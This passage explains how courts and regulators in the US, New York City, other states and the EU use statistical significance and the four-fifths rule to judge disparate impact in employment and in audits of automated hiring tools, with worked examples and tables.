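In Kayatta's view, the four-fifths rule could not fill the gap because its result depends on whether it counts the people selected or those rejected. Kayatta imagined a police force that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. The force passes because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs. If a court compared firing rates instead, a force that fired a single Black officer and nobody else would fail. In another example, a force gives a raise to 12 of 1,200 white officers and 3 of 500 Black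 officers. The next table adds pooled z-test results for these examples.

| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring model | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | Pass | 2.50 | 0.012 |
| 100 people per group | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | Fail | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Boston drug tests, share passed | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.99 | Pass | 7.14 | below 0.001 |
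| Imagined firings, share kept | 100% | 82% | 0.82 | Pass | 15.1 | below 0.001 |
| Imagined raises | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.60 | Fail | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The z-test gives the same result whether the auditor counts passes or failures, because the difference between the rates only changes sign and the standard error stays the same.

The department also objected that many officers took the test in several years, so the results were not independent. The court rejected this objection because the department had raised it too late and had offered no estimate of the effect. The objection was sound in principle, but even if every officer had taken all eight tests and received the same result each time, z would have fallen only from 7.14 to 7.14/√8 = 2.5, which is still significant at the 5% level.

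Combining the years did matter for individual plaintiffs. The disparity was 2.01 standard deviations in 2003, just above the threshold, and 1.95 in 2006, just below it. Yet Black officers were about six times as likely to test positive in 2006, compared with about five times in 2003.

Statistical significance was only the first of three steps. As the First Circuit recounted in 2016, the 2014 decision sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the department's test was job-related and necessary for its work, and whether the department had refused an alternative with less racial effect. Kayatta saw these two steps as a safeguard against lawsuits over trivial gaps, because the smaller the disparity, the harder it is to prove that an alternative would reduce it.

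### Courts that gave weight to the size of the gap

Other appeals courts have taken a different view. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit considered a written promotion exam that 50 of 64 Black candidates and 455 of 508 white candidates had passed. The ratio of their pass rates was 0.87, and the difference was 2.68 standard deviations. The court found no disparate impact from the exam because the gap was "of limited magnitude". It also noted that if just two more Black candidates had passed, the difference would have fallen to 1.98 standard deviations. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the Tenth Circuit also gave weight to the small size of a statistically significant gap.

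Employment lawyers Maatman and Riley (2014) saw a possible split between the circuits. The circuits do not divide neatly, since the Second Circuit itself wrote in 2012 that significance at the five-percent level is generally sufficient. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued for requiring practical significance.

The First Circuit objected that nobody can define practical significance precisely. That objection is fair for judges who have to choose a limit after a dispute has begun, but an auditor can set a tolerance in advance. The court's position also burdens large employers, which may have to justify a procedure because of a trivial gap.

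### Federal enforcement since April 2025

These cases concern disparate impact, a legal theory under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer did not intend it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the agency's interpretations of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. In its announcement, the Justice Department objected that the Guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employers' likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the opinion would require plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, which a significance test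 alone can't do.

According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*, such opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts. The law firm Littler notes that disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law. An employer can therefore still face a private lawsuit in which a court applies the standard-deviation rule or follows *Jones*.

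The four-fifths rule is in a weaker position because it comes from the agencies. According to the law firm Ogletree, writing before the EEOC had issued any final rule, the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Anyone citing the four-fifths rule as current federal guidance would need to check whether the rescission has taken effect. The calculation will stay in use either way because other rules and many audit tools have copied it.

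### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year of any automated tool they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions, and to publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The calculations cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

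The law does not require a significance test or a confidence interval, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.50 has met the audit requirement, although the result may help a plaintiff under other laws. The city's rules mention significance only in a provision that allows test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. They do not define the term. Significance is a property of a result rather than an audit, so the phrase presumably means that there should be enough data to give a reliable answer.

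Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. The 2% limit is a poor test of reliability because it depends on the group's share of the data rather than the number of people in it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 can be left out, even though a gap of five percentage points between it and a much larger group would be nearly five standard errors. A group of four must be included if the audit covers only 200 applicants. If a model gave every applicant a 30% chance of selection, regardless of group, it would select none of those four people in 24% of audits, and the group's impact ratio would be zero.

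Dividing by the highest rate is also a problem when there are many groups, because the highest observed rate is usually too high by chance. Combining sex with seven racial and ethnic categories gives 14 groups. Suppose the audit sample has 100 people from each group, and the model selects 30% of every group in the population. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 0.38 and the lowest about 0.22, a ratio of roughly 0.6. A reader who applied the four-fifths rule to the published table would conclude that this fair model had an adverse impact.

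### Other states and Europe

A 2023 draft rule for life insurers in Colorado is unusual in combining statistical significance with the size of the disparity. An insurer would have to investigate further if the difference in approval rates between racial groups was statistically significant and at least five percentage points. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are looser and do not prescribe a statistical test. In a discrimination case over an automated system, a court or agency may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results.

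The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Test sets must have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people the system will be used on. The Act sets no p-value threshold, sample size or maximum disparity.

European discrimination law has a kind of significance test stated in words. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether statistics cover enough people and whether they reflect purely chance or short-term effects. The case concerned a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, and the court thought the difference did not appear considerable on its face. It left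 the final assessment to the British courts and set no numerical threshold.
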